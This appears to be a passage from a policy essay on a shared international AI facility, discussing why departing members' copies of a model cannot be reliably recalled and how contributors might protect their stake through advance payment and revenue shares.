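A facility can end a former member's licence, but the copy of the model on the member's computers will still work. If the facility demands that the member delete it, inspectors can confirm that one copy was erased but can't tell whether others exist. The member may also have trained its own versions or distilled the model into a different one.

An arbitrator could order the former member to pay damages if the facility could prove that the member had kept a copy of the model. A government that had left on bad terms might ignore the order, and its own courts might not enforce it. If the facility has published the model, it doesn't know who has a copy.

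The facility could avoid the problem by offering only hosted access, but members with good reason to fear being cut off, such as a small country with a powerful neighbour in the project, may insist on a copy from the start. When the other members decide whether to agree, they should treat that copy as permanent, even if the licence requires its return.

A departing member can't take back everything it contributed. A can remove its computers, but B's money is already spent. C can ask the facility to delete its records, but the model will still have learned from them, and the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain it without them. C should therefore ask for some of its payment in advance, and for a share of the revenue for as long as the facility uses the model, even if C has left.
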